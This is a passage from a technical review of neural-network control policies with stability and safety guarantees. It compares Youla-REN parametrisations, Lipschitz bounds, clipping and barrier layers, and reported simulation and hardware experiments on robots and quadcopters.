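For observers of this form, the Youla class contains every controller with a contracting and Lipschitz closed loop. It also contains some controllers that guarantee only a tube, such as the one in the counterexample, so training may not end at a controller with the stronger property.

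### Model error and the gain of Q

As in the measured-state case, an inexact model makes the innovations depend on the actions. Suppose the true growth factor in the scalar example is again 1.3, while the observer uses 1.2. Without disturbance or noise, the observer's error becomes

e⁺ = 0.3e + 0.1x.

A constant extra action of 1 eventually moves the state by about 3.3 but the innovation by only 0.48. These two numbers are also the gains from the learned action to the measurement y and to the innovation. By the small-gain theorem, a residual policy on y is safe if its Lipschitz bound is below 0.3, and a Youla parameter is safe if its bound is below 2.1. If the true factor is 1.21, the limits rise to 0.48 for the residual policy and about 34 for the Youla parameter.

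*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (Pries and Ryll, 2025) notes that a quadrotor controller that feeds prediction errors to a REN also needs a Lipschitz bound. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* proves a similar gain condition for a controller built from a learned inverse of the model.

A single Lipschitz bound limits Q equally at all frequencies, although the model may be much less accurate for slow motions than for fast ones. Barbara and colleagues therefore place fixed linear filters before or after a Lipschitz-bounded REN. The filters let Q have a high gain at frequencies where its output barely affects the innovations, and the small-gain theorem then applies to the filtered signals.

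### Earlier tests of the Youla-REN

Wang and colleagues compared the Youla form with a learned policy on raw measurements for a linearised cart-pole whose sensors measured only the cart's position and the pole's angle. They trained RENs, LSTMs and two kinds of memoryless network in both forms, with ten seeds each. With the same network, the Youla form always performed better, and the Youla-REN performed best overall. The Youla-REN also did best with random search, which changes the parameters at random and measures the effect on performance. Every policy this search tried was stable, which would matter if the trials ran on real hardware.

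They also compared the Youla-REN's training time with that of an earlier method, which projects a recurrent policy onto a set of stabilising controllers after each gradient step. With 20 neurons, a training epoch took 0.03 seconds with the Youla-REN and 0.64 seconds with projection. With 140 neurons, the times were 0.18 and 36.8 seconds.

The 2023 paper by Barbara and colleagues moved to simulations of two nonlinear tasks, suspending a metal ball with a magnet and swinging up and balancing a pendulum attached to a rotating arm. The Youla-REN had a lower cost than an LSTM fed raw measurements in the first task and a slightly higher one in the second. The best learned policies matched nonlinear model predictive control. Networks trained without a base controller performed worse than the base controller alone.

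Tighter Lipschitz bounds on Q raised the cost but usually made the policy more robust to attacks on its measurements. On the pendulum task, however, a bound of γ = 25 made the policy less robust than some looser bounds did. The pendulum's base controller switched from a swing-up rule to a linear regulator within 30 degrees of vertical. Such a switch is generally discontinuous, so the theorem's smoothness assumption probably fails for this task, and the evidence for stability there comes from the simulations.

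### A cost that doesn't reward stability

The first experiment in *React to Surprises* used a nonlinear system with three states, two of which the policy measured with noise. The cost was

|u| + 500·max(|u| − u_max, 0),

which charges for control effort and heavily penalises actions above a soft limit u_max. It doesn't depend on the state, so the cheapest policy is to do nothing. Without control, small deviations of this system die out but sufficiently large ones grow without bound.

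Barbara and colleagues trained a Youla-REN with ten seeds. It achieved a much lower cost than the base controller, kept the action near zero most of the time and exceeded the soft limit only briefly. In the plotted runs, the state stayed stable even though the cost did not reward stability. The experiment shows that the class can reduce such a cost safely, but without a learned baseline it doesn't show how often an ordinary network would have failed.

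### Training on short horizons

The second experiment used a linear system with a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise (an LQG problem). The optimal controller is known and consists of a linear observer and a linear feedback. In this instance, which Doyle published in 1978, the optimal controller can be so fragile that a tiny change in its gain destabilises the loop. Good policies and unstable ones may therefore have almost the same parameters.

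The base controller was an LQG controller designed for a much smaller disturbance than the one in training. Barbara and colleagues trained on 100-second simulations and compared the Youla-REN with a residual REN, which received the raw measurements and had the same base controller. The Youla-REN's cost fell smoothly to nearly the optimum. The residual REN's cost never came close to the optimum and fluctuated widely between epochs and seeds. A slightly smaller learning rate left the residual REN almost no better than the base controller, and a larger one made the fluctuations worse.

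Some residual policies were unstable within the training horizon, such as the one at epoch 687 of one run. The policies at epochs 1,500 and 4,000 showed the delayed divergence described in the first section. Their cost over 100 seconds was below the base controller's, so a developer who checked only the training cost would have accepted them. The Youla-REN stayed stable in the long simulations at every stage that Barbara and colleagues plot.

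### A cart-pole with an unknown pole mass

The third experiment tested robustness to model error on a linearised cart-pole with a 1-kilogram cart and a 10-metre pole. The pole's mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms, but the observer assumed 0.2 kilograms. Barbara and colleagues adjusted the base controller so that it was stable over the whole range, and trained on batches of 64 random masses.

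For the Youla policy, they set the REN's Lipschitz bound to 1.7, after a filter that allowed larger gains at moderately high frequencies. The main baseline was a residual LSTM. They also trained LSTMs and feedforward networks as black-box policies, without a base controller.

| Policy | Training | Longer simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Youla with Lipschitz-bounded REN | Fast and smooth, to near the optimal cost | Stable over the whole mass range |
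| Residual LSTM | Frequent cost spikes from unstable policies | Good for most masses, unstable for small ones |
| Black-box LSTM | Succeeded only for some initialisations, after many more epochs | Best policy unstable beyond the training horizon |
| Black-box feedforward network | Unreliable, with large cost spikes | – |

With a light pole, the residual LSTM behaved almost like the Youla policy during the training horizon and then diverged. The Youla policy's cost was close to that of a time-invariant LQG controller designed for the true mass. An LQG controller designed for a mass of 0.2 kilograms did worse across the range, which suggests that the nonlinear Youla policy learned to adapt to the mass.

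An ablation study removed one component at a time. Making Q linear raised the final cost substantially, and removing the filter also raised it. Performance fell most when raw measurements replaced the innovations and the stability guarantee was kept, because the small-gain condition then required a much smaller Lipschitz bound. With the filters included, the residual policy that kept the guarantee could have only about 1/230 of the Youla policy's gain.

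This comparison is fairer than the one with the LSTM because both policies are provably stable. It shows that the choice of input matters even with the same base controller and type of network. However, the system is linear for each fixed mass, so engineers can calculate the necessary gains. Barbara and colleagues also concede that longer training horizons, larger batches or more tuning might produce stable black-box policies for this task.

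### What the designer must supply

The designer first needs a base controller that stabilises the real system. The contraction results require it to make the closed loop contracting from every starting state. Furieri (2026) points out in *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* that such controllers are rarely available for robots, while linear controllers that work near an equilibrium are routine. He proves that every controller that locally exponentially stabilises the equilibrium is the sum of a linear feedback and the output of a suitable locally stable system, which can be a recurrent network. A linear base controller is much easier to design, but the policy must measure the whole state. The theorem guarantees only that some region of attraction exists, and its size can change with θ.

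The second requirement is a contracting and correct observer. Designing one is a standard calculation for a linear system, but may be the hardest part for a nonlinear one. If the designer trains a REN as the observer, the innovations will contain the REN's prediction errors as well as the disturbances.

The observer's speed also affects learning. In the magnetic suspension task, the innovations from the base observer decayed so quickly that Q had little input. Barbara and colleagues added a second, slower observer just to compute the innovations. The theorem still holds as long as the second observer is also correct, contracting and Lipschitz.

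If the model is inexact, the designer also needs an upper bound on the gain from Q's output to the innovations. The guarantee is invalid if this estimate is too low, and the policy is limited unnecessarily if it is too high. Barbara and colleagues leave calculating tight bounds for complex robots to future work. They also recommend estimating disturbances as accurately as possible and passing the known part to the observer and Q in η. In the counterexample, if w = 2 were given to the policy and included in the observer, the observer's error would decay to zero and both runs would converge to x = 4.

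## The constructions compared on one system

Researchers have mostly tested these constructions on different problems, which makes their guarantees hard to compare. The scalar system from earlier is small enough to compare them by hand. With a disturbance w, it becomes

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, where |w| ≤ 0.1.

The state must stay between −1 and 1. The policy measures it exactly, and the actuator has no limits.

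### Clipping the action

A disturbance can move the state by 0.1 in either direction, so a safe action must keep 1.2x + u between −0.9 and 0.9. A projection layer clips the network's output to the interval from −0.9 − 1.2x to 0.9 − 1.2x. At x = 1 the interval is −2.1 to −0.3, so a raw output of 0 becomes −0.3. A slightly different raw output would also become −0.3, so the gradient through the layer is zero.

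The layer excludes no safe policy, because after any action outside the interval, some allowed disturbance pushes the state past its limit. But it doesn't make the state settle at zero. Suppose the network always outputs 0 and there are no disturbances. A state of 0.01 then grows by 20% each step until, after 25 steps, it reaches 0.9, where the layer holds it. A state of −0.01 ends up at −0.9. The policy is safe, but the loop is neither stable around zero nor contracting.

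### Bounding the slope

Now let u = −1.2x + g(x), where g is a network with g(0) = 0. The closed loop is x⁺ = g(x) + w. If g has a Lipschitz bound γ below 1, the distance between two runs with the same disturbances shrinks to at most γ times its size at each step. The loop is therefore contracting, and without disturbances the state goes to zero.

From a state between −1 and 1, the next state is at most γ + 0.1 in size, so γ ≤ 0.9 also keeps |x| ≤ 1. If γ is between 0.9 and 1, contraction is still guaranteed, but |x| ≤ 1 is not. For example, if g(x) = 0.95x and the disturbance stays at 0.1, the state goes from 1 to 1.05 and approaches 2.

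The bound also excludes some good policies. One example is a g that is zero up to |x| = 0.6, rises linearly to 0.8 at |x| = 1 and stays at 0.8 beyond that. Without disturbances, it takes the state from 1 to 0.8, then 0.4, then 0. It also keeps the state within its limits under every allowed disturbance. But its slope reaches 2, so no g with γ < 1 can reproduce it.

### Responding to past disturbances

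The policy can instead reconstruct the past disturbances ŵ from the model and use u = −1.2x + Q(ŵ), where Q is a stable operator (written M in the section on measured states). The loop becomes x⁺ = Q(ŵ) + w, which is stable for every stable Q. The base controller −1.2x has no memory and is a stable operator, so the completeness theorem applies, and some stable Q reproduces the policy with slope 2.

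However, |x| ≤ 1 holds only if |Q| ≤ 0.9, because the next disturbance can push in the same direction as Q. With Q = 10ŵ, the system is stable and the state returns to zero two steps after the last disturbance. But the starting state counts as a disturbance, so starting at x = 1 leads to a state of about 10.

Stability and constraint satisfaction therefore do not imply each other. The clipped policy can stay within the limits without settling, and the policy with Q = 10ŵ can violate the limits and still settle afterward.

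A designer can easily have both in this system. Let Q = 0.9·tanh(R(ŵ)), where R is a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) that is stable for every θ. The output of tanh never exceeds its input in magnitude, so Q is also stable, and |Q| never exceeds 0.9. A projection layer can achieve the same by enforcing |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.9|x|, which makes |x| a Lyapunov function when there are no disturbances.

The combination is easy because the action can move the state anywhere in one step. For the car in the braking example, a cap on Q at each moment wouldn't directly limit the position. Such systems also need something like a barrier function, and the layer that enforces it may interfere with the stability argument.

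### Eight constructions side by side

| Construction | Property guaranteed | Prior knowledge needed | Work per time step | Expressiveness | Known way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form constraint layer | Action meets linear limits | The limits at each state | A formula or a search over subsets | Approximates every continuous policy within the limits | Permitted actions lead to a state with no safe action |
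| Control-barrier-function layer | State stays in the safe set | Dynamics and a valid barrier function | A quadratic program | Approximates every continuous policy that meets a given barrier condition | Weak actuators or long time steps |
| Projection onto stabilising actions | State converges despite bounded model error | Linear model, error bounds, Lyapunov function | A formula or an iterative solver | Excludes policies that need another Lyapunov function | Actuator limits, or error bounds that are too small |
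| Action projection in reinforcement learning | Every executed action is safe | The safe actions at each state | Usually an optimisation problem | A perfect filter preserves the best safe return | Vanishing gradients stall training |
| Lipschitz-bounded policy | Limited response to sensor errors | None, but stability needs the gain of the rest of the loop | One pass through a network | Sandwich layers cover every network that passes the matrix test | Bound too small to stabilise an unstable system |
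| Recurrent equilibrium network | Contracting memory | None, but stability needs the gain of the rest of the loop | Neurons in sequence, or in parallel with R2DN | Approximates every contracting, Lipschitz system | Unstable loop around a stable network |
| Disturbance-based policy, state measured | Stable closed loop | Accurate model and base controller | A prediction and a REN | All stabilising policies, if the base controller is a stable operator and Q can be any stable operator | High gain in Q with an inexact model |
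| Youla-REN, partial measurements | Stable closed loop, in a sense that depends on the system | Model, base controller and observer | An observer update and a REN | For linear systems and standard nonlinear observers, all controllers with contracting, Lipschitz loops | Poor observer or underestimated model error |

The rows overlap because action projection in reinforcement learning is a way of training with one of the layers listed above it, and the last two rows both use a REN as the stable operator. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* lists alternatives to the REN that are also stable for every parameter value: certain state-space models, networks built from Hamiltonian systems, and Lipschitz-bounded networks.

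The table also shows that stronger guarantees require more from the designer. The two methods that guarantee a stable loop for the widest choice of policies need a model and a working controller before training starts.

### When the model or the safe set is wrong

Suppose the true growth factor in the example is 1.3, but the designer uses 1.2. The error adds 0.1x to the next state. The table compares this with two other mistakes: a disturbance twice as large as assumed and a limit that should have been 0.8.

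| Construction | Growth factor is 1.3 | Disturbance reaches 0.2 | True limit is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped action | State can approach 1.11 | State can reach 1.1 | State can exceed 0.8 |
| Slope bound γ = 0.9 | Contraction lost, and the state can grow without bound | Still contracting, but the state can approach 2 | Still contracting, but the state can exceed 0.8 |
| Any stable Q | Stability certain only if Q's gain is below 9 | Still stable | Still stable, with no limit on the state |

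The clipped policy degrades only mildly in this example because it corrects the state again at every step. With the slope bound, g(x) = 0.9x makes the real loop x⁺ = x + w, so a constant disturbance moves the state by the same amount at every step. With Q = 10ŵ, the reconstructed disturbances contain 0.1x, and the state eventually grows by about 5% per step.

A designer who expects the error can allow for it with tighter limits. Clipping 1.2x + u to the range from −0.8 to 0.8 keeps |x| ≤ 1 for both growth factors. A slope bound of 0.8 does the same and also restores contraction. These tighter limits rule out some policies that would be safe if the model were exact.

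The larger constructions also differ in how modelling errors affect their guarantees. A layer that only enforces actuator limits doesn't use a model, so a modelling error can't invalidate its guarantee. If a barrier layer's predicted rate of change is wrong, the layer may only keep the state within a larger set than intended. Projection onto stabilising actions is designed for a set of possible errors, and its guarantee no longer holds if the real error is outside that set. A REN stays contracting regardless of the system it controls, but the closed loop may not be contracting.

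For the last two rows of the main table, the guarantee still holds despite a modelling error if Q's gain is small enough, but it is difficult to know how small it must be. *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control with Stability Guarantees* (Zakwan, Massai and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem for small-gain designs. Its controller has a prescribed gain bound for every θ, but stability also requires an upper bound on the gain of the physical system, which can be hard to compute for a general nonlinear system.

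A wrong safe set affects only the guarantees that use one. If the set is too large, the layer enforces the wrong limit, and if it is too small, there may be no permitted action. Requiring |x| ≤ 0.05 in the example would mean keeping |1.2x + u| below −0.05, which is impossible. A stability guarantee avoids both problems because it does not require the state to stay inside a particular set.

### Three sources of lost performance

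A safe policy often costs more than an unrestricted one, but the safety requirement isn't always to blame. Let J\* be the lowest cost that any policy can achieve, J_safe the lowest cost of any policy that meets the requirement, and J_class the lowest cost that the chosen class can approach. If training ends at a policy with cost J(θ), its total loss is

J(θ) − J\* = (J_safe − J\*) + (J_class − J_safe) + (J(θ) − J_class).

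The three brackets measure the performance lost to the requirement, to using a class smaller than the set of safe policies, and to imperfect training. When every member of the class meets the requirement, no bracket can be negative.

The safety requirement can raise the cost. Suppose the task in the scalar example is to hold x near a target r = 1.5, and the cost is the average of (x − r)². The best safe policy keeps 1.2x + u at 0.9, which is 0.6 below the target. This adds 0.36 to the cost, whatever network is used.

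Some earlier results probably reflect this kind of loss. Tight Lipschitz bounds reduced the pendulum's reward and nearly doubled the error on the F-16 data. HardNet-Aff also had a higher control cost than an unsafe network in the unicycle task, but its barrier conditions were stricter than obstacle avoidance requires, so the need to avoid obstacles may explain only part of the gap.

Results on Yang and colleagues' aircraft task can roughly separate the cost added by the safety requirement from the cost added by the policy class or its training. The unsafe network had a cost of 712, model predictive control 1,347, and the network trained through a quadratic program 1,901. If model predictive control's trajectories met the same safety requirement, at least 554 of the 1,189 gap between the two networks came from the policy class or its training.

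**A class that is too small.** With r = 0.5, the requirement does not raise the minimum cost, since a safe policy can keep 1.2x + u at the target. But a policy with γ = 0.9 and g(0) = 0 keeps pulling the state towards zero. Let w be independent at each step and uniform on [−0.1, 0.1], so that its mean square is 0.0033. In the long run, the mean square of x is at most 0.0033/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.0175, so its root mean square is at most about 0.13. The cost is therefore at least (0.5 − 0.13)², or about 0.135, compared with 0.0033 for the best safe policy.

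Dropping the condition g(0) = 0 would remove this loss, but also the guarantee that |x| ≤ 1. The larger class would contain all constant functions, which have a Lipschitz constant of zero. The constant g = 0.5 holds the state near the target, but g = 2 violates the bound.

This loss also occurs when the fixed Lyapunov function rules out a stiffer controller that is still stable, and when the filter's safety margin stops the state at 4.9 instead of 5. The failure of spectral normalisation at Pong is another example, although slow training may have contributed. The clearest example is the cart-pole ablation, where performance fell sharply when the Youla policy received raw measurements and kept its stability guarantee.

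The clipping layer makes training harder, although it can represent the best policy for r = 0.5. At x = 1, that policy's action is −0.7. If the network's raw output is 0, the layer returns −0.3 and the gradient is zero, so this state provides no signal to move towards −0.7.

The same effect probably explains why several of Markgraf and colleagues' in-policy runs failed to converge, although the in-policy and environment versions have the same optimal values. On the portfolio task, Schneider and Kuhn's smooth layer outperformed the nearest-point projection under the same limits.

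A built-in guarantee can also make training easier, because excluding unstable policies removes sudden jumps in cost. On the LQG task, for example, the Youla-REN trained smoothly and the residual REN didn't.

### What an approximation theorem settles

A universal approximation theorem can show that J_class equals J_safe, because networks in the class come arbitrarily close to every permitted policy. But the theorem takes the permitted set as given and doesn't cover training, so it can't reduce the loss caused by the requirement or the third loss, which comes from training.

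Even the result about J_class holds only if the theorem's permitted set matches the real safety requirement. If a barrier condition is stricter than necessary, the networks approximate only the policies that satisfy it, and the class still excludes the other safe policies.

Two policies with similar actions must also have similar costs. This can fail near the stability boundary, where a small difference in action can have a growing effect over a long run. In the scalar system without disturbances, u = −0.21x gives x⁺ = 0.99x, while u = −0.19x gives x⁺ = 1.01x. Their actions differ by at most 0.02 on states between −1 and 1, but the state shrinks toward zero under the first policy and grows under the second. A class that guarantees stability excludes the second policy, but a theorem that only bounds the distance between actions doesn't exclude it.

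Universal approximation theorems are still uncommon for constraint layers. Min and Azizan compared HardNet-Aff with eight other methods for imposing hard constraints, including RAYEN and DC3, and listed universal approximation as unknown for all eight. Their comparison predates some layers, such as CAffNet.

### Comparisons on the same tasks

Most direct comparisons vary one part of a construction and keep the rest fixed. Li and colleagues, for example, kept the barrier conditions the same and trained policies with several methods, including the two described earlier and unrolling, which differentiates through every iteration of the solver.

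For 50 vehicles with direct speed control, unrolling gave a terminal cost of 15.0, compared with less than 1 for both Jacobian-free backpropagation and implicit differentiation. For five quadcopters, unrolling gave a lower terminal cost than the Jacobian-free method (0.066 against 0.123). Adding slack variables made implicit differentiation work on that task and lowered the terminal cost to 0.032, but they weaken the safety guarantee.

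The large differences on the first task must come mostly from training, since the barrier conditions didn't change. Inaccurate gradients don't fully explain them, because unrolling keeps the exact gradient and still performed worst. The ranking also changes between tasks, so the experiments don't identify a best method.

In Min and Azizan's unicycle experiment, training took 370 minutes for HardNet-Aff, 256 for the plain network and 638 for DC3. HardNet-Aff's closed formula was faster than DC3's repeated corrections, but training still took nearly two hours longer than for the plain network.

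In *R2DN*, Barbara and colleagues compared how computation time grows with expressiveness in two classes of recurrent network, RENs and R2DNs. They trained networks of increasing size from each class to approximate a nonlinear function that neither class contains, and measured expressiveness as the inverse of the test error. They timed the networks on batches of 64 sequences with 128 steps each. Time rose much faster with expressiveness for RENs. For gradient calculations, the fitted slope was 0.47 for RENs and 0.085 for R2DNs. This supports using R2DN for large models on a GPU, although one scalar function is a narrow test of expressiveness.

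The cart-pole ablation in *React to Surprises* (Barbara et al.) compares ways of using a gain limit, and every policy in it has a stability guarantee. Without a frequency filter, the Youla policy had a Lipschitz bound of 120 at all frequencies. The filtered version used a REN with a bound of only 1.7, but the filter multiplied the REN's gain. According to the filter's formula, the total gain could range from about 0.04 at the lowest frequencies to 3,400 at the highest. The filtered policy performed better, so the frequencies at which the policy could react strongly mattered more than the size of a single uniform bound.

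Comparisons between families are rarer. In Furieri and colleagues' valley task, the disturbance-based policy achieved a lower loss than an online barrier-function controller, but that controller optimized only two steps ahead, while the policy was trained on the whole task. The result therefore supports learning over a short-sighted correction, but provides little evidence about barrier layers trained end to end.

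### The largest systems and hardware tests

The largest control problem in these experiments is Li and colleagues' simulation of 100 quadcopters, which has 1,200 states and 400 controls. Training with the Jacobian-free method used about 1.6 GB of main memory, while training with implicit differentiation reached 33 GB and failed. The running cost per quadcopter was 4.6 with five quadcopters, 5.7 with 30 and 8.0 with 100. The routes may have become harder as the group grew, so this rise doesn't measure how much worse the method performs with more quadcopters.

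These numbers also overstate the difficulty in one respect, because the system consists of many similar quadcopters with only 12 states each. A single machine with 1,200 closely linked states could be much harder to control, because the designer would need a valid barrier function for the whole machine.

The stabilising classes have been tested on smaller systems. Furieri and colleagues controlled up to 12 simulated vehicles, and the three systems in *React to Surprises* have at most four states. A larger robot needs a stabilising controller, an accurate model and, if only part of the state is measured, a good observer. Network size isn't the main obstacle, since Sandwich networks with about 48 million parameters have been trained on images.

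State-space models might make the learned part faster to compute. They store memory in a linear system, so a GPU can process many time steps in parallel. Zakwan and colleagues use a diagonal memory matrix with complex entries, which takes less computation to simulate than the dense matrix in an earlier version. Barbara and colleagues note that researchers have yet to test such gain-bounded models at scale.

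Hardware evidence is limited, and the experiments cover different parts of the problem. Spectral normalisation helped a full-size humanoid walk without visible vibration, but its Lipschitz bound didn't prove that the robot would stay upright. *ORN-CBF* (2025) tested a safety filter with a learned barrier function on a wheeled robot. The filter was trained on synthetic data and ran at 200 Hz on the robot's own computer. The robot succeeded in all ten runs with random obstacles, while three versions of model predictive control running at 20 Hz succeeded in 20%, 40% and 70% of runs.

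Ten successes are encouraging, but a system that fails in a quarter of trials would still succeed in all ten about 6% of the time. The experiment also tested the filter, not whether training a policy through it helps. The same paper reports that a small Crazyflie quadcopter with four laser distance sensors used the filter to avoid obstacles.

Some hardware evidence also supports training with a filter. Markgraf and colleagues cite quadrotor experiments by Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2025) that confirmed that a penalty proportional to the filter's correction works better than a constant penalty or none. The experiments described earlier with disturbance-based policies and the Youla-REN were all simulated, so they don't show how much gain Q can safely have when the model comes from measurements of a real robot.
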